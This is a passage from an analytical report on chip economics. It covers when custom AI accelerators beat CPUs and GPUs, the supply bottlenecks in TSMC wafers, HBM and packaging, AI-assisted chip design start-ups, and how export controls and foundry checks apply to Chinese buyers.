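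Thompson and Spanuth think CPUs avoided this only because they improved so fast that a specialised chip was soon out of date. CPU performance per dollar rose by 48 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004, a rate that would multiply it by about 50 in ten years. From 2008 to 2013 it rose by only 8 per cent a year, which would roughly double it over a decade.

### When a buyer should leave

Their model compares two ways to spend the same money. The buyer can get one specialised chip, which starts out faster but never improves, or a series of CPUs, each better than the last. The specialised chip is the better choice if

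speedup ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

where r = ln(1 + yearly improvement in CPUs) and T is the number of years the money would have lasted if the buyer had spent it on CPUs. The right-hand side is the average performance of the CPUs over those years, relative to the first one. T depends on the price of the specialised chip:

T = (m / 2) × (1 + one-time cost / (unit cost × number of chips made))

Here m is the time a buyer keeps each CPU. The formula divides by two because Thompson and Spanuth assume that fixed costs make up half the cost of a CPU. They set m at four years, the unit cost at $50 for both kinds of chip, and the one-time cost at $30 million, the price of a design on an older process. The table gives their thresholds and the values of T that the formula implies.

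| Speedup over a CPU | Chips needed, CPUs improving 48% a year | T (years) | Chips needed, CPUs improving 8% a year | T (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 | 16 | 15,000 | 82 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 9 | 27,000 | 46 |
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 3 | 81,000 | 17 |

When CPUs improve more slowly, the threshold for a tenfold speedup falls to about a sixth of its previous value, and the threshold for a twofold speedup falls to less than a tenth. But the values of T are a weakness. At 27,000 copies, each specialised chip costs about $1,160, the price of 11.6 CPUs. That many CPUs would last a buyer 46 years, longer than any company keeps a chip.

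Suppose instead that the owner replaces the specialised chip after four years, and could otherwise spend the same money evenly over those years on CPUs that keep improving. With the same inputs, the threshold for a tenfold speedup falls from about 83,000 chips to 37,000. Slower CPU improvement still pushes buyers towards specialised chips, but the effect is about twofold instead of sixfold.

The thresholds are proportional to the one-time cost. If design and masks cost a tenth as much, the 27,000-chip threshold in the table falls to 2,700. Cheaper chip design therefore moves buyers from CPUs to specialised chips, as slower CPU progress does.

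The cost of rewriting software deters some buyers from switching to specialised chips. Thompson and Spanuth assume $11 per line of code, so a program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million to the one-time cost. Microsoft Office, with about 45 million lines, would add about $500 million, raising the number of chips needed to justify switching for a tenfold speedup from 27,000 to more than 450,000. The same cost discourages buyers who have switched from switching back.

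### The fragmenting cycle

Thompson and Spanuth fear that these departures will lead to more departures. As CPUs improve more slowly, people replace their computers less often, and some buyers switch to specialised chips. Chipmakers then have fewer sales to pay for the next generation, which slows CPU improvement further. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing PCs every five to six years, up from four.

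The rising cost of factories makes the cycle worse. The 2021 version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* reports that the cost of a leading-edge factory rose by 11 per cent a year over 25 years, or 13 per cent with process research included, while the chip market grew by only about 5 per cent a year. Manufacturers covered the gap by taking over the sales of rivals that gave up, and the number with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by 2014–16. If those trends continued, only one manufacturer would be left at some point between 2026 and 2032, and a single new factory for each node would cost as much as the whole industry earned in a year. Thompson and Spanuth meant this to show that the trends could not continue, and they expected manufacturers to release new nodes much more slowly.

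Three groups of users would have to rely on CPUs. Some run programs, such as databases, that gain little from specialised hardware. Others, such as a scientist running a rare calculation, need too few chips to justify a custom design. The third group is made up of thousands of small users who might together need enough chips but have no practical way to order jointly. Cloud companies can help this last group by paying to develop a chip and renting out access to it, as Google now does with the TPU and Amazon with Trainium.

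### The case for a golden age

Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, accept that progress in general-purpose chips has slowed. They estimate that CPU progress fell from 52 per cent a year in its best period to 3 per cent a year by the late 2010s.

One limit on modern CPUs is that they must predict which instructions to run next. A CPU may be working on 60 instructions at once, about 15 of which are branches, where the program can take either of two paths. To waste less than a tenth of its work, it must predict each branch correctly 99.3 per cent of the time, which gives it about a 90 per cent chance of getting all 15 right. In tests, an Intel Core i7 discarded an average of 19 per cent of its instructions. Adding processor cores also helps less than their number suggests. If just 1 per cent of a program must run in sequence, 64 cores make it only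 about 35 times faster.

Hennessy and Patterson disagree with Thompson and Spanuth about the consequences of the slowdown. They see it as an opportunity for new kinds of chips, open instruction sets and faster design methods, and predicted a "Cambrian explosion" of computer architectures. They noted that small experiments were already cheap, at $14,000 for 100 chips of one square millimetre each.

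Hennessy and Patterson also see some hope for programs that no special chip suits. In one example, engineers rewrote a matrix multiplication from Python, a slow language, into C, which made it 47 times faster. Using every core, arranging the data better in memory and using vector instructions made it more than 62,000 times faster than the original. They admit that this overstates the typical gain, but they think many programs could run 100 to 1,000 times faster. At 8 per cent a year, CPUs would take 60 years to improve a hundredfold. The software gain comes only once, and until recently few companies could afford the programmers needed to achieve it.

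Since 2019 the rapid growth in specialised chips has been more in the number of designs than in their use. Dozens of start-ups have built AI chips, and several of these companies have closed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips still provide over 60 per cent of all AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest.

### Ideas that lose because no chip suits them

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

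Unsuitable hardware held back neural networks for decades. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard way to train them, by the 1960s, and by 1989 had combined it with the type of network that later dominated image recognition. But CPUs were slow at large matrix multiplications, so deep networks took too long to train. That changed only when researchers began to train them on GPUs, which were designed for graphics. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to teach a network to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

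Hooker expects specialised chips to make such losses more common. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Chip companies have little reason to fix this. A chip pays for itself only if the use it was designed for lasts more than about three years, so they design for methods that already have a market. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion models, which might be better than transformers but lack efficient hardware.

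This is hard to test, as Hooker acknowledges, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks may simply have been a worse idea. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers also influence hardware. If they write algorithms for chips that are not yet common, they create a market for those chips. They can also adapt an idea to the hardware they have, as DeepSeek did with a form of attention that suits ordinary GPUs.

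Hooker proposes making new combinations of hardware and software cheaper to explore, so cheaper chip design should help unusual ideas. She estimated that a next-generation chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. A research group can now test a small circuit on a shared manufacturing run, but it still needs a sponsor for a chip large enough to train a model, and GPUs keep improving while it looks for one.

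### Have AI chips slowed down?

Price data show no slowdown in the improvement of AI chips. Epoch AI divides the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. This figure rose by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a likely range of 36 to 66 per cent, almost the same as the 48 per cent rate for CPUs from 2000 to 2004.

Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, when most buyers were still getting Nvidia's H100, and then roughly doubled each year as they moved to Blackwell. The data cover so few chip generations that the figure of 49 per cent a year depends heavily on when the series starts and ends. But a longer comparison, over nine years, gives the same rate, since Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016.

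| Chip | Performance per dollar, late 2025 (H100 = 1) | Spending in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.00 | $0.6 billion |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | $15.5 billion |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | $32.0 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3 billion |
| Google TPU, sixth generation | 5.88 | $1.6 billion |

Custom chips look far better than GPUs on this measure, but Nvidia's new chips account for most of the improvement. In the last quarter of 2025, Trainium2 and the sixth-generation TPU made up about 5 per cent of spending and 11 per cent of the performance bought. Without them, the average for that quarter would have been only 6 per cent lower.

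Epoch AI warns that the comparison favours the custom chips because it uses what their owners pay for them, not what an outside buyer would pay. The gap is smaller when based on measured performance. In tests by SemiAnalysis, Google's seventh-generation TPU delivered up to 50 per cent more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the best GPUs and TPUs have doubled performance per watt every two years. Meta's custom MTIA chip performed 2.1 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. Demand for computing has grown faster than efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train the largest models was doubling every year as of 2025.

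Peak speed may understate recent progress because it ignores memory and the links between chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index that includes both. Li uses the index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

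This evidence doesn't show how CPU users are doing. Epoch AI's hardware dataset covers more than 180 AI accelerators but no CPUs, so it can't show whether the slow lane that Thompson and Spanuth describe exists. Their CPU figures end in 2013, and Hennessy and Patterson's end before 2019.

### Does AI pay for everyone's chips?

Buyers who moved away from CPUs have spent far more than before, often at the same factories, rather than leaving those factories short of money as Thompson and Spanuth had feared. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware was $111 billion in nine months of 2025, about a third of the entire chip industry's revenue in 2016. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. TSMC also makes AMD's CPUs and Apple's phone processors on its leading nodes, so AI buyers now help pay for the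 process research behind them.

AI also creates demand for CPUs directly. AI agents spend much of their time running programs, searching and handling files, tasks that run mostly on CPUs. Roach (2026), in *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI*, writes that CPUs have "taken center stage" over the past six months as agents have developed.

But CPU buyers now compete with AI companies for factory space. Foundries are raising wafer prices, and Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A small company buying CPUs gets better transistors because of AI, but may pay more for them or wait longer.

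The GPU has replaced the CPU as the general-purpose chip that custom chips have to beat. Thompson and Spanuth's formula fits this contest better than the one it was written for. With a unit cost of $5,000, IBS's figure of $590 million for a 3 nm design, and GPUs improving by 49 per cent a year, a custom chip twice as fast as a GPU is worth building only if about 200,000 are made. T is then about three years, a realistic life for an AI chip. Google ships that many TPUs in roughly three weeks, but a company that needs 20,000 chips would pay $29,500 per chip in design costs alone. The real threshold is lower, because the formula assumes that a GPU sells for twice its unit cost and Nvidia charges much more than that. If GPU progress slowed as CPU progress did, many smaller companies would also have a reason to switch to custom chips.

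Cheaper chip design would let more buyers switch from GPUs to custom accelerators, but it would also cut the cost of developing the next GPU, so Nvidia and AMD would need fewer sales to pay for it.

### AI that improves its own hardware

AI could also speed up chip progress, and better chips would speed up AI in turn. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought distinguish three feedback loops: AI can improve AI software, improve chip technology and, with robots, help build more chip factories.

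Models of these loops depend heavily on a number often called r, which is how many times AI's efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If AI does the research, higher efficiency means more research effort, so each gain can help produce the next. When r is 2, each doubling takes about 29 per cent less time than the one before. When r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before, and progress fades unless people add more chips or researchers. Nobody knows r for chip design, and an improvement can only speed up the loop once it reaches the machines that do the research.

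| Loop | What improves | Delay in a recent case |
|---|---|---|
| Software | algorithms, training methods, kernels | under two weeks for Codex to double Jalapeño's throughput at some settings |
| Chip technology | chip designs and manufacturing processes | about 41 months from OpenAI's first hiring to most of Jalapeño's planned output |
| Chip production | number of factories and data centres | about two years to build a gigawatt data centre |

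The Jalapeño project shows how little time faster design alone can save. Only about 16 of its 41 months came before tape-out. Halving those 16 months with AI would have shortened the project by about a fifth, and even if design had taken no time, the project would still have lasted about 25 months. Hennessy and Patterson made a similar point in 2019, suggesting that hardware teams could work in four-week cycles on simulators, FPGAs and trial layouts, but not on manufactured chips.

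Parts of the 25 months could be shortened. The factory takes only two or three months to return first samples, and AI could speed up some of the testing and software work that follows. A company can also start its next chip before the last one ships, as Meta does, though it then learns less from each chip before starting the next. New chips spread quickly once they reach volume production. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so chips less than a year old provide about 70 per cent of it.

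The gains from AI in chip design have been small so far. If AI saved 5 per cent of Jalapeño's area, as the earlier estimate assumed, and the whole saving went into performance per dollar, the gain would equal about six weeks of progress at 49 per cent a year.

Software has improved much faster than chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which Thompson co-wrote, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. Cheaper chips account for a factor of about 1.5 a year, which leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 for better models, better software and lower profit margins. If Li's larger inference gains also applied per dollar, chips would account for about 2.6 and the rest for 1.9 to 3.8. If AI-designed chips raised the growth in performance per dollar from 49 to 100 per cent a year and nothing else changed, the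 price of a given score would fall about seven- to thirteenfold a year instead of five- to tenfold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in a 4 December 2026 post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates were usually too high.

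Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, by contrast, describes AI progress as "dominated by scale" and estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Kaplan's evidence is better for Claude, because he knows what Anthropic used, while outside researchers often have to estimate. His evidence is weaker for other companies, and it covers recent years, whereas Epoch AI's trend goes back to 2020.

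Even if Kaplan is right, better chips matter to the software loop. He calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test new algorithms. A chip that does twice as much work per dollar lets them run twice as many experiments on the same budget, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from cheaper hardware.

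## Supply data on who can build frontier AI chips

To turn a finished chip design into a frontier accelerator, a company needs wafers from a leading-edge factory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. The factories that make the wafers and memory need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Cheaper design does not increase the supply of any of these.

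### Wafers and the machines that print them

TSMC makes essentially all the logic chips (processors, not memory) in AI data centres, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Its only rivals at the newest nodes are Samsung and Intel. Hutcheson (2025), in *The R&D Crisis redux*, calls TSMC "the last stronghold of logic". About 20 years ago, chipmakers kept the cost of process research bearable by merging and collaborating, but Hutcheson sees little room for further mergers.

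Even a well-funded rival could not catch up with TSMC quickly. On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, Wei said that developing a new process, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Switching foundries is also slow, because a customer has to learn the new process, make test chips and plan capacity years ahead.

Large customers help pay for new capacity in advance. SemiAnalysis reports that for over a decade only Apple could do this at scale, and that Apple's manufacturing purchase commitments grew from $8.7 billion in 2010 to $71 billion in 2022. Nvidia can now do it as well. Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* (2026) describes how even Apple has to compete for TSMC capacity.

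Factory space limits TSMC's 3 nm output more than machines do. TSMC has run short of cleanrooms and has to build new ones before it can install more equipment, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). In the meantime, it is converting some 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. Its second Arizona factory should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, followed by an extra 3 nm factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2028, according to 张.

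TSMC says it plans with its equipment suppliers well in advance and expects no equipment bottleneck. Other buyers of EUV machines may be less confident about supply. An analyst on the July call said that ASML had just announced it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028, and asked whether rivals might take the extra machines. TSMC won't use High-NA EUV, ASML's newest and most expensive type, until 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production.

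### Memory and packaging

Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. All three had effectively sold out by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expect nearly four times with HBM4. Memory makers used to accept this because HBM earned them more. The shortage has raised the price of ordinary memory so much that its profit margins now match or exceed those on existing HBM contracts. Customers who want more HBM will therefore probably have to pay more for it. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025.

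TSMC also runs most of the world's CoWoS packaging lines, and Wei told analysts in July that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Four months earlier, Chiam and colleagues had written that packaging was tight but easing and that 3 nm wafers were the main bottleneck. Both may have been right at the time, because each part of the supply chain expands at its own pace. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply by September.

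Customers have alternatives to CoWoS. Packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor offer similar services. Intel's EMIB joins dies through small silicon bridges embedded in the package and uses much less silicon than the full-size wiring layer in the original form of CoWoS. Amazon and Google have begun to adopt EMIB. Wei said TSMC welcomed such alternatives because more packaging elsewhere lets TSMC sell more wafers.

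### How Epoch AI estimates each company's share

Chip designers don't publish how many wafers or memory stacks they use. Epoch AI estimates the figures for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon by comparing what their chips need with what the world produces:

1. It estimates how many of each chip a company made in each quarter, starting from sales. It then adds unsold stock and chips that export controls stranded.
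2. It moves that production back in time, because a chip uses its parts before anyone sells it. The model assumes about ten weeks for the logic wafers and eight for HBM and packaging.
3. It converts chips into parts, allowing for defects. If 30 chips fit on a wafer, 70 per cent of them work and 97 per cent of those survive packaging, a million finished chips need about 49,000 wafers.
4. It estimates the total supply of each part and divides the company's use by that total.

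The fourth step uses a different method for each part. For wafers, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which is about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Epoch AI assumes TSMC has 90 per cent of the world's capacity, so it puts the world total at about 445,000. For packaging, it interpolates between analysts' figures for TSMC's capacity at the end of each year. For HBM, it divides a supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share.

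| Part, 2025 | Nvidia | Google | AMD | Amazon | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 59% | 13% | 9% | about 7% | 87% |
| HBM, by value | 69% | 8% | 7% | 6% | 90% |
| Wafers, 3 to 5 nm | 7% | – | – | – | 10% |

AI accelerators took nearly all the HBM and packaging in 2025 but only about a tenth of the advanced wafers. Phones and PCs used most of the rest, and AI companies could outbid phone makers, so wafers were the easiest of the three to get. The scarcest part changed from packaging to HBM during the period. The four designers used 98 to 99 per cent of TSMC's packaging around the end of 2024, then 83 to 86 per cent from the second quarter of 2025, while their share of HBM reached 97 per cent by the end of 2025.

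The annual totals are more reliable than the quarterly ones and agree well with estimates from JP Morgan and TrendForce. The largest uncertainty for custom chips is inventory. Google's and Amazon's partners hold the unfinished chips, so this inventory doesn't appear in either company's accounts, and Epoch AI probably understates what both use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the dataset also doesn't list Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and others separately, and groups whatever they use under "Other".

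### Who gets the capacity in 2026

Epoch AI's data end with 2025. For 2026, the best public figures are Morgan Stanley's forecasts of each customer's demand for CoWoS wafers, reported in 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS*, a Chinese account of the competition for packaging.

| Customer | 2026 (thousand wafers) | Share | 2027 (thousand wafers) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780 | 56% | about 1,200 | 45% |
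| Broadcom | 300 | 22% | 484 | 18% |
| AMD | 130 | 9% | 530 | 20% |
| Amazon, with Alchip | 88 | 6% | 126 | 5% |
| MediaTek | 40 | 3% | 180 | 7% |
| Marvell and GUC | 31 | 2% | 124 | 5% |
| Cisco and Xilinx | 15 | 1% | 16 | 1% |
| Total | 1,384 | | 2,682 | |

Broadcom's and MediaTek's rows include Google's TPUs, and Broadcom's also includes its network switches. AMD's jump in 2027 comes partly from CPUs for AI agents. ASE and Amkor will package many of these CPUs, so the table shows demand across the whole industry, not only orders at TSMC.

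Forecasts of this kind change quickly. In May, Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's 2026 share at about 595,000 wafers, or 60 per cent, which implies a total of roughly a million. Customers competing for capacity also have reason to exaggerate. Wei said he believes each customer's forecast, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres, including the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

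Supply is also growing fast. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) reports a rumoured monthly output about three times the 2025 level, though new equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. Supply-chain sources put the shortfall at about 20 per cent in mid-2026 and expected it to halve by the end of the year. Another estimate is that it will widen again in 2027, to about 700,000 wafers.

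AI companies are also taking over the 3 nm wafers that phones used to fill:

| Share of TSMC's 3 nm output | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, according to UBS | 35% | 72% |
| AI, according to Chiam and colleagues | just under 60% | 86% |
| Nvidia, according to UBS | 10% | 30% |
| Broadcom, according to UBS | 10% | 16% |
| Apple, according to UBS | 38% | 14% |

The two estimates of AI's share for 2026 differ by more than 20 percentage points, perhaps partly because Chiam and colleagues count the CPUs and network chips that surround the accelerators. Both estimates show the share rising steeply.

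A newcomer ordering 100,000 AI chips would need less than half a per cent of the 3 nm wafers TSMC aims to produce in a year. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 437,000 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would make about 1.5 million seventh-generation TPUs, or roughly 14 per wafer. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need about 7,300 wafers. TSMC's 3 nm target is 165,000 wafers a month, or about 2 million a year, according to Zeng (2026) in *Foundry 2.0*.

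Newcomers lack priority at TSMC. Chiam and colleagues call the company the "kingmaker" among customers competing for 3 nm wafers, and say it favours AI companies because they buy larger, more expensive chips and commit to purchases years ahead. Chip companies now negotiate packaging more than a year in advance. A start-up with one design and no sales can't easily offer a multi-year commitment, and TSMC's credit limits make large orders even harder.

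Companies usually get around this by hiring a design partner that already has a place in the queue. Marvell and GUC, a Taiwanese design-service firm, mostly build chips for other companies, and Morgan Stanley expects their combined packaging demand to quadruple in a year. This suggests that more companies are gaining access, although through intermediaries. Wei also told analysts there were "a lot of new players in the AI industry", and OpenAI is a clear example. But OpenAI had Broadcom's help and one of the largest budgets in the industry, so its success is weak evidence of an ordinary company's chances.

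### The claim that cheap design opens the field

Several start-ups argue that design is the barrier and that AI can remove it. Architect Labs, the company behind Redwood, raised $24 million in seed funding in June 2026. It wants to create a "designless semiconductor industry", according to MBTmag's *New Firm Emerges from Stealth*. The name is modeled on "fabless" companies, which design chips but leave manufacturing to foundries. A designless company would supply only its workload and receive a finished chip. Dina (2026), in *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*, reports that the investors include Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and one of AlphaChip's defenders.

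Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip work, founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate chip design. It raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion. Cognichip, a Californian company with a similar aim, launched in 2025 with $33 million.

TYLsemi, which launched in July 2026 with $43 million, depends less on AI. It plans to combine ready-made chiplets with a customer's own design and to manage the packaging and supply chain. According to Wheatley (2026), *Custom AI chip design startup TYLsemi launches with $43M in early-stage funding*, the company says this will cut the cost of a custom accelerator by almost half and take less than half the time. Its chiplets would spread one-time costs as Feng and Ma modelled. Halving the $300 million cost in the earlier example would lower the break-even volume from 16,700 chips to about 8,300.

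These are still claims about the future. Architect Labs has not yet manufactured a chip, and TYLsemi says only that it is working with several large customers. One 3 nm mask set costs nearly $40 million, more than Architect Labs' entire seed round, so its customers would have to pay for it.

The comparison with fabless companies also has a weakness. TSMC opened up manufacturing by building factories and selling their capacity to anyone, whereas a designless service adds no capacity, so its customers still have to queue for the same wafers, memory and packaging. TYLsemi's plan accounts for this by including the supply chain, but a company with $43 million has little to offer a memory maker whose customers are offering to pay for its manufacturing equipment.

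### Was design ever the scarce input?

The spending figures support the view that design cost wasn't the main constraint, at least for the largest companies. The four designers in Epoch AI's data used $52 billion of components in 2025, including $31.5 billion of HBM. IBS estimates that designing a 3 nm chip costs $590 million, so that sum would have paid for about 88 designs. Nvidia alone used $13.4 billion of components in the last quarter, enough for about 23.

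A design can also be copied for free, but every chip needs its own memory. If design became free tomorrow, the number of accelerators made in 2027 would barely change, because the HBM and packaging lines will be full anyway. New designs would mostly shift capacity between companies, and the extra bidders might raise the price of scarce parts.

But spending understates the importance of design. Microsoft and Tesla both had money and access to TSMC but still struggled with their own chips. A good design also gets more computing out of the same wafers.

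Some chip designers, such as Cerebras and Taalas, avoid the HBM bottleneck by keeping the weights on the chip. A company entering the market while HBM is sold out may do better with an unusual design than with a cheaper version of Nvidia's chips. It would still need wafers, and the more weights it keeps on the chip, the more wafers it needs.

### Where cheaper design would let more companies in

Cheaper design helps most when the parts are easy to buy and few chips are needed. Suppose a robot maker needs 20,000 chips. IBS put the cost of designing a 28 nm chip at about $40 million in 2022, which would be $2,000 per chip. If everything except a $1 million mask set became ten times cheaper, that would fall to about $245. The same improvement at 3 nm would still leave a design cost of $4,750 per chip, mostly for masks.

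Devices outside data centres are the natural market for custom chips. Robots, drones, cameras and wearables have limited power, so they gain from specialised circuits, and their chips usually don't need HBM or CoWoS. Architect Labs modelled Redwood using Samsung's 8 nm process, which avoids competition for TSMC's newest nodes. According to MBTmag, Architect Labs expects demand for custom chips in fields including robotics, autonomous systems, defence and wearables.

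Sources disagree about how easy it is to get capacity on older processes. Wei said in July that demand for them was not strong outside a few areas, such as power-management chips and image sensors. Chen (2026) reports in *AI hands foundries pricing power* that AI demand has spread to networking, power-management and other supporting chips and tightened capacity on the older 8-inch lines. The two accounts may describe different foundries, since TSMC concentrates on the more profitable kinds of older chip. Either way, a small customer can probably find a foundry for a 28 nm design more easily than for a 3 nm one. The customer may have more trouble getting memory, because HBM production is crowding out the ordinary memory that small devices use.

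### China as a test of design without manufacturing

China can design good AI chips but can't make enough of them. TechNode reported in December 2026 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was using Huawei's Ascend 950 accelerator for substantial live traffic on the V4.1 Flash model. That is strong evidence that Huawei's design and software are good enough for real customers.

Huawei struggles to make enough chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work per watt.

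The supply chain explains much of the gap. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. Huawei's foundry, SMIC, makes 7 nm chips with older machines that print the finest layers in several passes, and each extra pass adds cost and the risk of defects. The 910C's reported yield is only about 20 per cent, so tripling it would triple Huawei's output from the same wafers without any change to the design.

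Memory may soon limit Huawei as much as wafers do. The US restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to Chinese customers that month, before the rules took effect. A 910C uses eight stacks, so seven million would be enough for 875,000 chips, or about 17 months of production at Huawei's 2026 target rate. Other Chinese companies will have taken some of the stacks, and once the stock runs out, Huawei will depend on Chinese HBM.

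China lacks EUV machines, foreign HBM and access to TSMC all at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of each one. Its chip designers have also faced restrictions on software.

### Export rules and foundry checks

The US restricts exports of finished chips, the parts and machines needed to make chips, and design software. The rules on finished chips have changed most often. In April 2025 the US stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, which Epoch AI estimates stranded 600,000 to 700,000 units. AMD also had to write down its equivalent chip, but recovered some of the loss late in the year when it received licences. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse applications to sell chips like Nvidia's more powerful H200, and began to review them case by case. The controls on HBM have changed less, and Epoch AI says they have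 effectively closed the Chinese market.

US controls on design software have followed a similar course. Since 2022 the US has required a licence to export software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the type TSMC uses at 2 nm. In May 2025 it told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop selling most design software to China without a licence, then withdrew the order in early July during trade talks. Such limits still matter when AI agents design chips, because today's agents run conventional layout and checking programs. Open-source programs could replace these, but the chips would be slower.

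Limits on what China can import don't work if a foundry unknowingly makes chips for Huawei. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC traced the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had them all. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses two dies, so that is enough for about a million 910Cs before packaging losses.

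The Commerce Department responded in January 2025 with a rule that changed what foundries have to assume. If a customer orders a logic chip at 16 nm or below, the foundry must presume that it is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The foundry can set that presumption aside in either of two ways:

- **Who designed it.** The designer is on a US list of approved companies, or has its headquarters in Taiwan or a close US partner country and meets certain conditions. The foundry has to collect information about the less established designers and report its sales to them.
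- **How large it is.** The finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, and the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms the count. The limit rises in later years for chips without HBM.

Thirty billion transistors fill about 150 square millimetres at 3 nm, where about 200 million fit in each square millimetre, and about 330 square millimetres at 7 nm. Olofsson's 16 nm chip, with 4.56 billion transistors, would be well under a 30-billion limit. Most chips for robots and phones would be too, but a data-centre accelerator would exceed it.

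### Would more designers make the checks harder?

Cheaper design would remove a useful warning sign. Until recently, designing a large AI chip took hundreds of engineers, so an order from an unknown company raised questions about where the design came from. If a few people and an AI system can design one, a front company looks much more like an ordinary start-up. TSMC already failed to catch Sophgo, which was a real chip company.

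AI could also make copied designs harder to recognise. A foundry can compare a new layout with known Huawei chips, but an agent could rewrite the same architecture into RTL and a layout that look quite different. Designless services would also make screening harder, because the foundry might never deal with the company that wants the chip. But such a service would know the chip's intended workload, which a foundry usually doesn't, and regulators could require it to check its customers.

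Some of the checks don't depend on knowing who designed a chip, so the number of designs matters less than it seems. A foundry or packager can estimate the number of transistors in any chip. Splitting a large accelerator into several small dies doesn't avoid the transistor limit, because the rule counts the whole package, unless someone ships the dies unpackaged for assembly elsewhere. Frontier chips also need HBM and advanced packaging, which few companies sell, and each sale is another chance to identify the customer.

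Order volume is the hardest thing to hide. A hundred unknown companies ordering 1,000 small chips each would create more paperwork, but none of them would get enough chips for a large data centre. The Sophgo order was for millions of dies. TSMC already checks on its customers' data centres for commercial reasons, and extending those checks to every order of large dies above some number of wafers would be much less work than investigating every new designer. The checks would miss a buyer who spread one design across many small companies, an evasion that cheap design makes easier.
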